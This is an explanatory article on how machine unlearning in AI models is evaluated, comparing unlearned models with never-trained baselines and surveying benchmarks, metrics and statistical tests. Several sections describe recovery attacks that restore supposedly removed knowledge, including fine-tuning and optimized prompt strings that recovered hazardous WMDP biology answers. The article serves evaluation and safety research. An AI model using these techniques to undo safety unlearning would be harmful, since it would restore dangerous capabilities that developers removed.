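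However, the file may have strengthened the conclusion. Suppose 70 percent of never-trained models store the conclusion, and all models trained with the file do. If every unlearned model still stores it, the method fails the behavioural test. The method also fails the stored-information test if the newsletter leaves any doubt, because a file that named Spain would not have strengthened the same conclusion.

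### Skills learned from the forget set

The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer must delete a collection of geography exercises that it used without permission. The original model learned from them how to work out a location from travel times and train connections. The retained documents describe the woman's journeys without naming a country, and the original model can infer from them that she lives in Portugal. After unlearning, the model no longer recites any exercise, but it retains the skill and still infers the country.

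This is a failure by the behavioural criterion if a never-trained model can't find the country when it has the same clues but lacks the skill. The inference isn't independent, because it relies on what the model learned from the forget set. But the exercises contain nothing about the woman. Given the retained documents, the weights hold no additional information about where she lives, so the model passes the stored-information test for her country.

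Here the behavioural verdict is right for the owner of the exercises, as it was for the owner of the mathematics solutions. Changing the target of the stored-information test wouldn't easily fix the problem. An organization could have begun a year later, but distances couldn't have combined differently, so the definition has no alternative world to compare with ours. Deeb and Roger accept that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as programming, because a capability would be hard to split into independent parts. Roger is more hopeful that many skills depend on removable pieces of knowledge, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax.

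### Facts that take long reasoning or tools

Ordinary mutual information does not depend on how much work it takes to extract an answer. If the retained documents imply the woman's country through a chain of a thousand steps, they contain as much information about it, by this measure, as if they stated it.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed a measure of information that accounts for the work needed to extract it. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods someone can use. H𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average error those methods can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H𝒱(Y) is the lowest they can achieve without X.

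I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y) − H𝒱(Y | X)

An encrypted message contains the same information as the decrypted one, but it is almost useless to someone who can't break the code. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, though no calculation can increase ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

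With invented percentages, the woman's case might look like this:

| How the model answers | Never-trained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 | 55 |
| After long written reasoning | 60 | 62 |
| With web search | 98 | 98 |

The behavioural verdict depends on the reasoning budget in each row. The unlearned model clearly fails when both models must answer immediately, but it is almost equal to the never-trained model after long reasoning. Under the stored-information criterion with ordinary mutual information, the unlearned model passes at every budget if the retained documents determine the country, because a reader with unlimited time could work it out from them. The version based on usable information agrees with the first row, where both models answer immediately, because someone with no time to reason can get the country from the unlearned model but not from the never-trained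 one.

An evaluator who wants to detect stored traces should therefore compare the models' immediate answers. To find out what users can learn, the evaluator should allow the models as much reasoning as users get. The web search row provides little evidence about the weights, because both models can read the answer on the employer's website.

How long a model can reason also affects which facts count as unguessable. Roger distinguishes information that an AI would find very hard to rediscover from information it could probably rediscover with enough thinking time. He would still remove the second kind where developers monitor their models' written reasoning, but he expects that as AI becomes more powerful, there will be more abilities that can't realistically be unlearned. A set of facts that was independent for Llama 3 when it answered immediately in 2024 may not be independent for a current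 model that can reason for an hour.

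## What experiments find when models have never seen the answer

To judge whether an unlearned model has kept a fact, an evaluator needs to know how a never-trained model does on the same question. The figures given so far for the woman's country were invented, but since 2025 several research teams have measured actual performance, mostly on small fine-tuned models.

### Correct answers about invented authors

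In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B using TOFU, the benchmark of 200 fictional authors. The original model had learned about all 200 authors, and the never-trained model had learned about only 180. The researchers asked both models 400 questions about the other 20. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each question in five ways that left out the author's name and other identifying details. For example, "What is the profession of Elvin Mammadov's father?" became "What career did the parent of a male Azerbaijani novelist pursue?"

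GPT-4o then judged whether each response revealed specific information from the correct answer that nobody could have guessed from the question. The table shows the percentage of responses it counted as leaks.

| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Never-trained model | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| Negative preference optimization | 8.50 | 3.15 |
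| CURE | 2.25 | 4.80 |

CURE, the researchers' own method, is a form of suppression. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a component that checks each draft answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites the answer if it finds a match.

The never-trained model leaked answers it had never seen on 95 of the 400 direct questions. RMU leaked far less than the never-trained model on these questions, which suggests that it removed or suppressed too much. On indirect questions, RMU leaked four times as often as the never-trained model and nearly as often as the original model. A benchmark with only direct questions would have rated RMU above the never-trained model.

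Kim and colleagues conclude that behaving like a never-trained model is not enough, and aim for as little leakage as possible. That goal makes sense for preventing disclosure, but the 95 answers can't be failures of deletion, because this model had nothing to delete.

### Resemblance, wording and scoring

Some of the 95 answers reveal very little. The never-trained model answered that Baku inspired Elvin Mammadov through its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which is close to the correct answer but would fit a writer from almost any old city. It answered correctly that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen, but that is the likelier answer to such a yes-or-no question about an author. Its answer to a question about how Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender is harder to dismiss, because it described her as a member of the LGBTQ+ community, as her deleted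 profile does.

Kim and colleagues think the model inferred such answers from similarities between the retained and forgotten authors. GPT-4 wrote all the profiles, so a model trained on 180 of them learns a good deal about the other 20. One response supports their explanation. When asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim had written outside her usual genre, the model correctly named historical fiction and added that she drew on knowledge from her parents' professions. The reference answer doesn't mention her parents, so the model probably picked up that detail from other profiles.

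The wording of the questions also helps the never-trained model. Asking whether an author "ever" ventured into other genres suggests that she did, and historical fiction is a natural guess. The never-trained model's leak rate fell from 23.75 to 3.60 percent when the rewritten questions left out the names and details. The original model's rate fell by about the same factor, because many of the rewritten questions could refer to several authors, so the drop doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

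Lenient scoring probably accounts for part of the rate as well. GPT-4o was instructed to count a response as a leak only if the model could not plausibly have produced it without having seen the answer. By that criterion, all 95 leaks are mistakes. But in borderline cases, GPT-4o was instructed to count a leak if any fact in the response matched the correct answer, so in practice the rate measures matching content rather than memory.

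Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, show how much the scoring rule can matter. They trained one model on the profiles of 97 invented people and a second, the never-trained model, on only 60 of them, then asked both to identify the other 37. The original model scored 62.2 percent and the never-trained model scored zero when the score depended on naming the right person. They scored 45.2 and 27.6 when it depended on overlap in wording with the correct answer, but the never-trained model's score came entirely from phrases that biographies tend to share.

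An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking Llama 3.1 the 400 questions before any training on TOFU. Its correct answers would have to come from the wording, the scoring or general knowledge. If the never-trained model answered more questions correctly than Llama 3.1 did, the additional correct answers would come mostly from what it had learned about the retained authors.

### Checking that the original model had learned the facts

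Khan and colleagues compare unlearned models with a never-trained model but refuse to call it a "gold-standard oracle", because the retained data may contain information related to the forget set and the model reflects only one of several equally valid training recipes. They also check that the original model had learned the forget set, since otherwise a low score after unlearning would not show that unlearning had worked.

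Their models answer multiple-choice questions about images, with 100 questions in the forget set and 900 in the retain set. A setting qualifies only if the original model beats the never-trained model by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set and the two differ by no more than 3 points on the retain set. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions each model answered correctly.

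| Model and question set | Original model | Never-trained model | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 99 | 81 | Yes |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 95 | 77 | Yes |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 98 | 77 | Yes |
| Qwen, MMBench | 100 | 82 | Yes |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 99 | 85 | No |
| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench | 18.9 | 6.2 | No |

On the first two question sets, the never-trained models answered 77 to 85 percent of the questions correctly. Khan and colleagues attribute this to inference from the retained data. Inference is probably only part of the reason, because the models could also see the picture and had learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Although they had not been trained on 100 particular questions, they had still encountered the subjects of those questions.

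The 15-point limit is a choice, and it is roughly three times the sampling error in the gap, which is about 4 or 5 points with 100 questions. Qwen missed the limit by one point on ScienceQA, and the researchers excluded that setting instead of lowering the limit. The rule also excludes the cases that people disagree about. In the earlier invented example, the two models' scores for the woman's country differed by only 5 points. A forget set of such facts would not qualify, so experiments that use this rule show little about how unlearning methods treat derivable facts.

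Duplicate questions can spoil the comparison. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in another order. A random split of 1,000 rows would put a copy of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the researchers removed the copies before splitting the data.

They then produced 234 unlearned models with six methods at three strengths. In 64 of them, accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70 percent. Of the other 170, 132 were closer to the never-trained model's accuracy on the two sets of questions than the original model was. But in 159 of the 170, the internal activations had moved further from the never-trained model's. Scoring more like the never-trained model therefore didn't mean that a model had become similar to it, though activations can also differ just because a method changed the weights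 a lot.

### A closeness measure that rewarded leftover knowledge

Even a comparison with the right never-trained model can mislead if the evaluator asks the wrong questions. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, using different random seeds to produce 45 cases. For each case, they built a never-trained model by repeating the training without the forget set. They tested 820 unlearned models in total.

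Researchers often measure success by how closely an unlearned model's predictions match the never-trained model's on the sentences used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung rephrased the deleted facts and found that the unlearned models that did well on this measure had kept many of them. The models' loss on the rephrased facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts the model had never learned. Loss measures how improbable a text is under a model, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so these models gave the deleted facts about 17 times as much probability as they should have.

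This is probably because many unlearning methods train against particular sentences, so a paraphrase can still bring out the fact. Between 77 and 87 percent of the models unlearned with such methods failed a test on rephrased facts.

Never-trained models also differ from one another. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on a rephrased fact typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 in one family of models, with larger shifts for a tenth of the facts. If an unlearned model differs from a never-trained model by less than this, the difference may be no more than the variation between retraining runs.

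The researchers had also planned to certify unlearned models using fixed limits. These set how much retained knowledge a model could lose and how closely it had to return to the original model after relearning the deleted facts. The never-trained models met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 cases. The limits were too strict, because even the original models hadn't learned the retained facts well enough to meet them. Without this comparison, readers might have blamed the unlearning methods for failing a test that retraining also fails.

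A model that only suppresses answers could still pass the revised tests. In one trial, the researchers lowered the original model's scores for the words in the answers it was meant to forget by a fixed amount. The model kept all its knowledge, but in 12 of the 45 cases it passed every test that relied on outputs alone.

### Control facts that no model has learned

An evaluator without a never-trained model might instead use control facts, which are invented facts of the same kind that no model was trained on. If the unlearned model assigns the deleted facts no higher probability than the control facts, it has apparently forgotten them. This test worked well as a first screen for arbitrary facts. Yang and Yeung found that it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the never-trained model in 44.

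The screen failed on TOFU. The never-trained model's loss on questions about the deleted authors was between about 0.5 and 2 nats, compared with about 8 on the control questions. The screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and it would presumably have rejected a perfectly unlearned one too. The low loss doesn't prove that the never-trained model had inferred the facts, since learning the style of TOFU's answers can also lower loss, but the control questions were the wrong standard in either case.

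Yang and Yeung prove that this problem arises more generally. Without a never-trained model, an evaluator can be unable to distinguish a case where the retained data imply the deleted fact from one where they don't. The evaluator must then reach the same verdict in both cases, and under the proof's assumptions that verdict is wrong in at least one. In the woman's case, questions about made-up employees would show how often a model guesses Portugal without evidence, but not how often it infers Portugal from the newsletter about her commute.

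A partial substitute for retraining without the fact is to take a model from before it learned it, put the supporting evidence in its prompt, and measure how probable the fact becomes. In a controlled experiment with facts that varied in how inferable they were, this estimate put the cases in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.97), but its average error was 1.7 nats, larger than the usual difference between retraining runs. The method can show that a fact is derivable but not the never-trained model's exact score, and the evaluator has to know which documents contain the evidence.

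### Recovery attacks that teach the answer

Recovery attacks have produced striking evidence against unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions RMU had reduced to 29.9 percent. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4 percent, close to the original 64.4. Five examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology. In other cases, though, the attack may supply the information it appears to recover, and then even a model that had forgotten everything would fail the test.

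Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before the TOFU dataset existed, so it had never learned about the fictional authors in the dataset. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on questions about other authors. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though it had no knowledge of them to recover. The same rise in a model that had undergone unlearning would have looked like a successful attack.

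This also supports the view that a model can infer facts about TOFU's forgotten authors from the retained ones. But part of the rise may have come from the model practising the multiple-choice format. It may also have learned to spot correct options by their form, as with the cybersecurity questions whose right answer was often the longest.

Prompts can carry information too. Some attacks use an optimizer to search for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits if the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Specifying the right option for 55 percent of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

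The calculation shows only that there is enough room for the answers. The program works from fewer than ten questions, and it can't encode answers it has no access to. Feng and colleagues therefore gave it indirect access in an experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it memorized the answers, then used that model to find a string that worked well on seven questions. When they gave the string to the same Llama model without the extra training, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried answers across, but it may also have helped the model use biology it already knew. A model that had never learned any biology would have been a better test.

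### Running the same attack on a never-trained model

Researchers can control for this false positive by running the attack on a never-trained model, with the same examples and the same amount of training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 20 to 60 percent. If it raises the never-trained model's accuracy from 20 to 55 percent, the attack taught or prompted most of the answers. If the never-trained model reaches only 22 percent, most of the recovered answers depend on the forget set. Deeb and Roger used this control for their random birthdays, and a model that had never seen the birthdays stayed close to chance after the attack.

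An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows why unlearned models need to be compared with a never-trained model. The researchers took the questions each model got wrong and changed the order of the answer options. In one setting, the unlearned models then answered 26 percent of these questions correctly in every new order. The never-trained model had the same rate on the questions it had missed, so that rate alone is not evidence of hidden knowledge. In another setting, the researchers had shuffled the options during training so that the models would learn the answers and not just their positions. There the rate was 25 percent for the unlearned models and 6 percent for the never-trained model.

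Khan and colleagues read the second result as a sign that unlearning had suppressed knowledge without removing it. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the never-trained model had got only 18 questions wrong, so its 6 percent is a single question. Those 18 were also the hard questions, whereas an unlearned model's wrong answers can include many questions that the never-trained model gets right without having seen them. Recovering one of these may only restore an ability to infer the answer. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that the never-trained model can't answer.

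Comparison with a never-trained model can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. If the unlearning method damaged the model, the model may learn more slowly from the attacker's examples. It could then score the same as the never-trained model even though it still holds traces of the forget set. Evaluators should therefore also check how quickly each model learns unrelated material.

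### Ranking the loss on each forgotten item

Traces of deleted data are hardest to detect when a model never trained on that data already does well. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for such cases, using models that match photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. A model retrained without certain people still ranked another photograph of the right person first for 90.3 percent of the deleted photographs, because it had learned to match people in general. Successful matching therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained on someone's photographs.

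The test uses loss instead, because training on a photograph usually lowers the model's loss on it. For each deleted photograph, the researchers compare the tested model with several others that went through the same training procedure and never saw that photograph:

rank = (½ + number of comparison models with a lower loss) ÷ (number of comparison models + 1)

A tie counts as half. Suppose four comparison models have losses of 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 on a photograph, and the tested model has a loss of 1.7. Two of the five losses are lower and the tested model ties with itself, so its rank is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5. If the tested model had trained on the photograph, its loss might be 0.3, lower than all the others, and its rank would be 0.1, the minimum with four comparison models. The researchers average the ranks over all the deleted photographs. If the tested model, like the comparison models,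 never trained on them, it is equally likely to take any place in the order, and the expected average is 0.5.

The comparison models have to share the tested model's training procedure because a better procedure lowers the loss even on photographs a model has never seen. Suppose that ordinary retraining gives losses twice as high as those above: 2.4, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.8. The tested model's loss of 1.7 would then be the lowest, and its rank would fall to 0.1 even though it retains nothing from the photographs. Among models from its own procedure, its rank stays at 0.5 because better generalization lowers all five losses together and doesn't change their order.

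The same reasoning would apply to the woman's country. If every comparison model can infer Portugal from the newsletter, they all have a low loss on it, and the loss of an unlearned model that also infers it would rank near the middle. If the unlearned model had also kept something from her file, it would tend to be more confident than the others, and its loss would rank lower. The test would have nothing to detect only if the newsletter made all the models equally confident.

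To check that the test can find a leak, Chen and colleagues used a network with a switch. When the switch is off, the network uses only weights that received no training signal from the deleted photographs. Turning it on adds weights trained on all of those photographs, which lowered the average rank from 0.500 to 0.100, the minimum. They repeated this for 376 deleted people in each of five versions of the network, and all but three of the 1,880 average ranks were at the minimum.

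The 0.500 average would be the same whatever the models remember, because the researchers ranked the five models against one another. The informative figures are the fall and how much individual never-trained models vary. Their average ranks had a standard deviation of 0.085, almost six times what the theory predicts, so the test can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.17 or more. The planted leak shifted the average by 0.40, but it was as large as a leak can be.

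Smaller leaks are harder to see in the average. In a separate experiment with 676 deleted people, the researchers let the model keep training on 2 percent of them, or 14 people. The overall average didn't reveal the leak until the share reached 5 percent. But when the researchers sorted the people by each person's average rank, all 14 were among the lowest 15. An evaluator should therefore look at individual items as well as the average, especially since a deletion request usually comes from one person.

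The results were less clear on two other network designs, where never-trained models varied so much that the test could not detect a leak of ordinary size. On these designs, turning on the switch also raised the average rank to about 0.9 instead of lowering it, apparently because the added weights no longer worked properly. A high rank can therefore be a warning sign too.

The researchers report the rank only for their own design, which keeps the deleted photographs away from the main weights from the start. Applying the rank to a method such as gradient ascent would take more work, because gradient ascent itself raises the loss on deleted items. Each comparison model would probably have to go through the same unlearning step to cancel out this effect too.

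### Small models, invented facts and fine-tuning

These experiments show that a never-trained model can score well above zero, and that a test should be tried on such a model before anyone uses it to conclude that unlearning failed. They are a poor guide to how a current commercial model would score, because the language models tested had at most 8 billion weights and mostly answered without written reasoning. A larger model that reasons at length would probably infer more of the derivable facts.

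Using invented facts ensures that a model hasn't seen them before, but it can distort the score in either direction. Profiles written by one language model follow patterns, which makes facts about TOFU's forgotten authors easier to guess than facts about real strangers. Random birthdays are harder to guess, because they can't be inferred from any other fact. A real person's country, employer and commute help predict one another, and neither kind of invented data reproduces that well.

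How the models learned the facts also matters. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks which first teach a model new facts don't reflect a deployed model, in which the forget set is entangled with everything else the model has learned. TOFU's 180 retained authors are all in one small dataset, so inference may be easier than from clues scattered across a main training run. Fine-tuned facts may also be easier to remove, as the birthday experiments suggested.

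Peleg and colleagues test unlearning on real events, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After unlearning with RMU, a Llama model with 3 billion weights revealed 4 percent of 25 facts about the disaster when asked directly, down from 92 percent. Including answers to indirect questions, which didn't name the shuttle, raised the total to 80 percent. Much of that is probably leftover knowledge, because a model could hardly infer that the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. But every version of this model was trained on text about the disaster, so nobody can say how many of the other facts it could have inferred without that training.

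Only a few studies have removed material before the main training run. They include work on retrained models that still completed deleted web pages and work on models trained on filtered biology data.

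## How a recovery threshold is calculated

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a set of facts from a model. An evaluator runs the same recovery attack on the original, never-trained and unlearned models, then tests each on the removed facts with four-option questions. In this invented example, the original model gets 64 percent right, the never-trained model 34 percent and the unlearned model 40 percent. Whether 40 percent counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator compares it with.

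### Three scores for one attack

Deeb and Roger divide by the original model's accuracy after the same attack:

recovery rate = unlearned ÷ original = 40 ÷ 64 = 62.5%

This gives credit for lucky guesses, so an evaluator might first subtract the 25 percent that blind guessing would score:

share above chance = (unlearned − chance) ÷ (original − chance) = 15 ÷ 39 = 38%

The evaluator could also subtract everything the never-trained model achieves, whether by luck, inference or learning from the attack itself:

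share above the never-trained model = (unlearned − never-trained) ÷ (original − never-trained) = 6 ÷ 30 = 20%

| | Accuracy after attack | Recovery rate | Share above chance | Share above the never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25 | 39 | 0 | −30 |
| Never-trained model | 34 | 53 | 23 | 0 |
| Unlearned model | 40 | 62.5 | 38 | 20 |
| Original model | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

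At a recovery threshold of 50 percent, the unlearned model fails on recovery rate but passes on the other two scores. At 30 percent, it also fails on the share above chance. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a published threshold. Scoring the never-trained model is also useful, because here it would fail a 50 percent limit on recovery rate despite having nothing to unlearn.

When the forget set added little to the original model's accuracy, a small change in the unlearned model's accuracy causes a large change in the share recovered. In the earlier example, the original model names the woman's country 95 percent of the time and the never-trained model 90 percent. An unlearned model at 93 percent would have recovered 60 percent of the difference, or only 3 percentage points. For such facts, the unlearned model's lead over the never-trained model in percentage points is more informative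 than the ratio.

Reporting only the best of several results can also raise the score. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the attacker's data, and kept the best result. This makes sense when looking for the strongest attack, but the best of 36 noisy results will usually beat chance (25 percent) even if the model knows nothing. If the 36 results were independent, the best would average about 32 percent on 157 questions. They aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. Selection alone may still explain the 31.2 percent that Deeb and Roger report as the best score of a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. Subtracting a never-trained model's score, rather than 25 percent, corrects for the selection, provided the evaluator selects that model's best result in the same way.

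### How much 157 questions can show

Each of Deeb and Roger's test groups had 157 questions. If the test in the example had the same number, and the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 157 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 157) ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −5 to 17 points. Even if the other figures were exact, the share above the never-trained model could be anywhere from −16 to 56 percent.

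Both models answer the same questions, so an evaluator can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them question by question. If one model is right and the other wrong on only a fifth of the questions, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, though the confidence interval still just includes zero. An evaluator who treats the results as independent would need about 500 questions for a gap of 6 points to be statistically significant.

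So 157 questions are too few to show whether this model does better than a never-trained one. If a model passes unless the evaluator proves a difference, this one passes, and developers have a reason to use short tests. If the developer has to prove that there is no important difference, this model fails. The evaluator could also report the result as undetermined and write more questions, which seems right when they take little work to write.

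### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equal and checks whether the data would be unlikely if they were. A non-significant result may mean that the models are alike, or only that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the models differ by a meaningful amount until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as 5 points. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the unlearned model scores at least 5 points above the never-trained model and one for whether it scores at least 5 points below. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap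 to lie entirely between −5 and 5.

In the example, that interval runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the evaluator has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. Even if both models had scored exactly 34 percent, the interval from 157 questions would have extended nearly 9 points either way, which is too wide to show equivalence. The evaluator would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence between two truly equal models.

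*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to image classifiers that had unlearned one kind of object. The recovery attack averaged a model's internal activations on five images of the forgotten object, then checked whether activations for other images of it were closer to that average than to the averages for other objects. On a dataset with ten kinds of object, three versions of an unlearning method left recovery at 93 to 94 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for a model never trained on the forgotten object and 25.5 percent for a network with no training at all. The three versions were equivalent to one another within 5 points, and all were clearly worse than retraining.

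On a dataset with 100 finer categories, the three versions scored 25.5 to 27.4 percent and the never-trained model scored 25.5 percent. None of the versions differed significantly from the never-trained model, but Habbati and colleagues warn against concluding that the method worked as well as retraining. The attack was too noisy on this dataset to show even that two versions 1.9 points apart were equivalent. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 40 forgotten categories instead of ten.

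People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failure to show equivalence as evidence against it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning had returned language models to their state before fine-tuning, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one measure of narrative voice, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin, yet the test did not establish equivalence. The paper calls equivalence "rejected", which is too strong, because a test can fail simply for lack of data.

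The formal definitions of unlearning don't specify the margin. Yoon and colleagues, for example, leave both the measure of distance and the tolerance open. Habbati and colleagues set their margin at 5 points because recovery varied by 3 to 4 points between training runs. That variation determines how small a difference they could detect, but it is a poor guide to how large a difference matters. A developer whose results varied more between runs would get a wider margin and pass more easily, without better protecting the person whose data it deleted.

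### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, scores unlearning with a significance test. For each question about a deleted author, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for answer length. They calculate these ratios for the unlearned model and for one never-trained model, then compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any given ratio, each model has some share of questions below it, and the test finds the largest gap, D, between the two models' shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues treat a high p-value as strong forgetting and use the conventional 0.05 as the threshold.

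With n questions for each model, the p-value falls below 0.05 when the gap D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n). This limit is 0.30 for two deleted authors (40 questions) and 0.10 for 20 authors (400 questions). A model with a gap of 0.20 would therefore pass the smaller task with a p-value of about 0.4 and fail the larger one with a p-value of about two in ten million, even though its difference from the never-trained model is the same. To test for equivalence instead, an evaluator would fix the largest acceptable D and require evidence that the true gap is smaller.

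Failures on TOFU are easier to interpret than passes. None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on the two-author task, where the test is most lenient, so those models did differ from the reference. Some methods reached it on larger tasks, but by then their models were often producing gibberish. A model that assigns equally low probability to right and wrong answers can have much the same truth ratios as a never-trained one, so TOFU also scores how useful the model remains.

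The result also depends on which version of the right answer the evaluator uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn information about two authors. They reported forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the best score. On the standard measure, which uses paraphrased answers, the score improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after, but with the original wording it was −31.05 after unlearning. When asked, the unlearned model still correctly said that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

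### MUSE's privacy score and FADE

MUSE, the benchmark built on news articles and Harry Potter, uses a margin but no significance test. Its privacy score starts from the probability that a randomly chosen deleted article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one, which statisticians call the AUC. If the model treats deleted and unseen articles alike, the AUC is 0.5. Lee and colleagues compare it with the never-trained model's:

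privacy score = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of never-trained model) ÷ AUC of never-trained model

A model passes if its score is between −5 and 5 percent. On the news articles, the never-trained model's AUC was 0.47, so an unlearned model needed an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49 to pass. The original model's AUC was close to 0, because nearly every deleted article scored as more familiar than the unseen ones. Of the eight methods, plain gradient ascent came closest to passing, with a score of 5.2 percent, though it damaged retained knowledge.

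MUSE scores recitation, question answering and privacy separately, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. One method lowered the recitation score for the deleted articles to 1.2, far below the never-trained model's 20.8. But the model still scored 54.6 on questions about the articles, so about 70 percent of the gap between the never-trained and original models on that measure remained. Its privacy score was 105.8 percent, which means the deleted articles had become conspicuously unfamiliar to it.

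Cho and colleagues avoid choosing reference answers at all. Their measure, FADE, compares the probabilities that two models give to whole answers, which the models write themselves:

FADE = average of log(N ÷ U) over the never-trained model's answers + average of log(U ÷ N) over the unlearned model's answers

N and U are the probabilities that the never-trained and unlearned models give to an answer. If they always agree, FADE is zero. The sum needs both halves because the unlearned model might give reasonable probabilities to the never-trained model's answers and still often write answers that the never-trained model would never produce.

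Cho and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question from each model. They also measured FADE between never-trained models from different training runs to estimate how close to zero a successful method could get. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came near that level. In a similar test on image generators made to forget Monet's style, two never-trained models differed by 0.27. The original model scored 84.4 and the four unlearned models scored between 172 and 335, so unlearning had moved them further from the reference.

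But a high FADE doesn't show that the model has kept anything. When Cho and colleagues asked about the profession of one author's father, the never-trained model guessed occupations such as videographer or dermatologist. One unlearned model repeated the word "narratives", and another sometimes said that it didn't know. Both unlearned models behaved very differently from the never-trained one, but neither revealed the father's profession. FADE is useful for testing whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but less useful for measuring how much an attacker recovered.

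If no method matches a never-trained model exactly, an evaluator could use a looser standard. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model than to the original. This avoids failing a model over harmless side effects of unlearning, but it is lenient. Applied to accuracy in the four-option example, it would pass any score from 34 up to 49 percent, so nearly half of what the forget set added could remain.

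### One never-trained model is a weak reference

Retraining with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, produces a different never-trained model. Cho and colleagues' three never-trained models assigned probabilities of about 30 percent, 6 percent and 0.2 percent to "a professional videographer" as the father's job.

Suppose accuracy in the four-option example varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. A never-trained model that scored 30 percent instead of 34 would raise the share recovered from 20 to 29 percent, and one that scored 38 percent would lower it to 8 percent. Adding questions doesn't remove this variation, but averaging the scores of five never-trained models would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.8 points.

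The simplest rule is to fail any unlearned model that scores higher than the reference. If the reference is a single never-trained model, this rule would fail a perfectly unlearned model, one that behaves exactly like a never-trained model, about half the time. With 19 never-trained models, the evaluator could fail only those unlearned models that score higher than all 19, which a perfectly unlearned model would do about 5 percent of the time. The rank test for deleted photographs applies the same reasoning to each item.

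The original model varies as well. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers often train one model and then run the unlearning method on it several times. The total variance of the result has two parts:

total variance = variance between trained models + average variance between unlearning runs on the same model

Repeating only the unlearning step measures the variation that unlearning introduces but misses the variation from training the original model. Two of the methods Lanyon and colleagues tested involve no randomness, so repeating them on one model gives the same result every time and makes them look perfectly reliable. The results of those two methods varied widely across eleven separately trained image classifiers.

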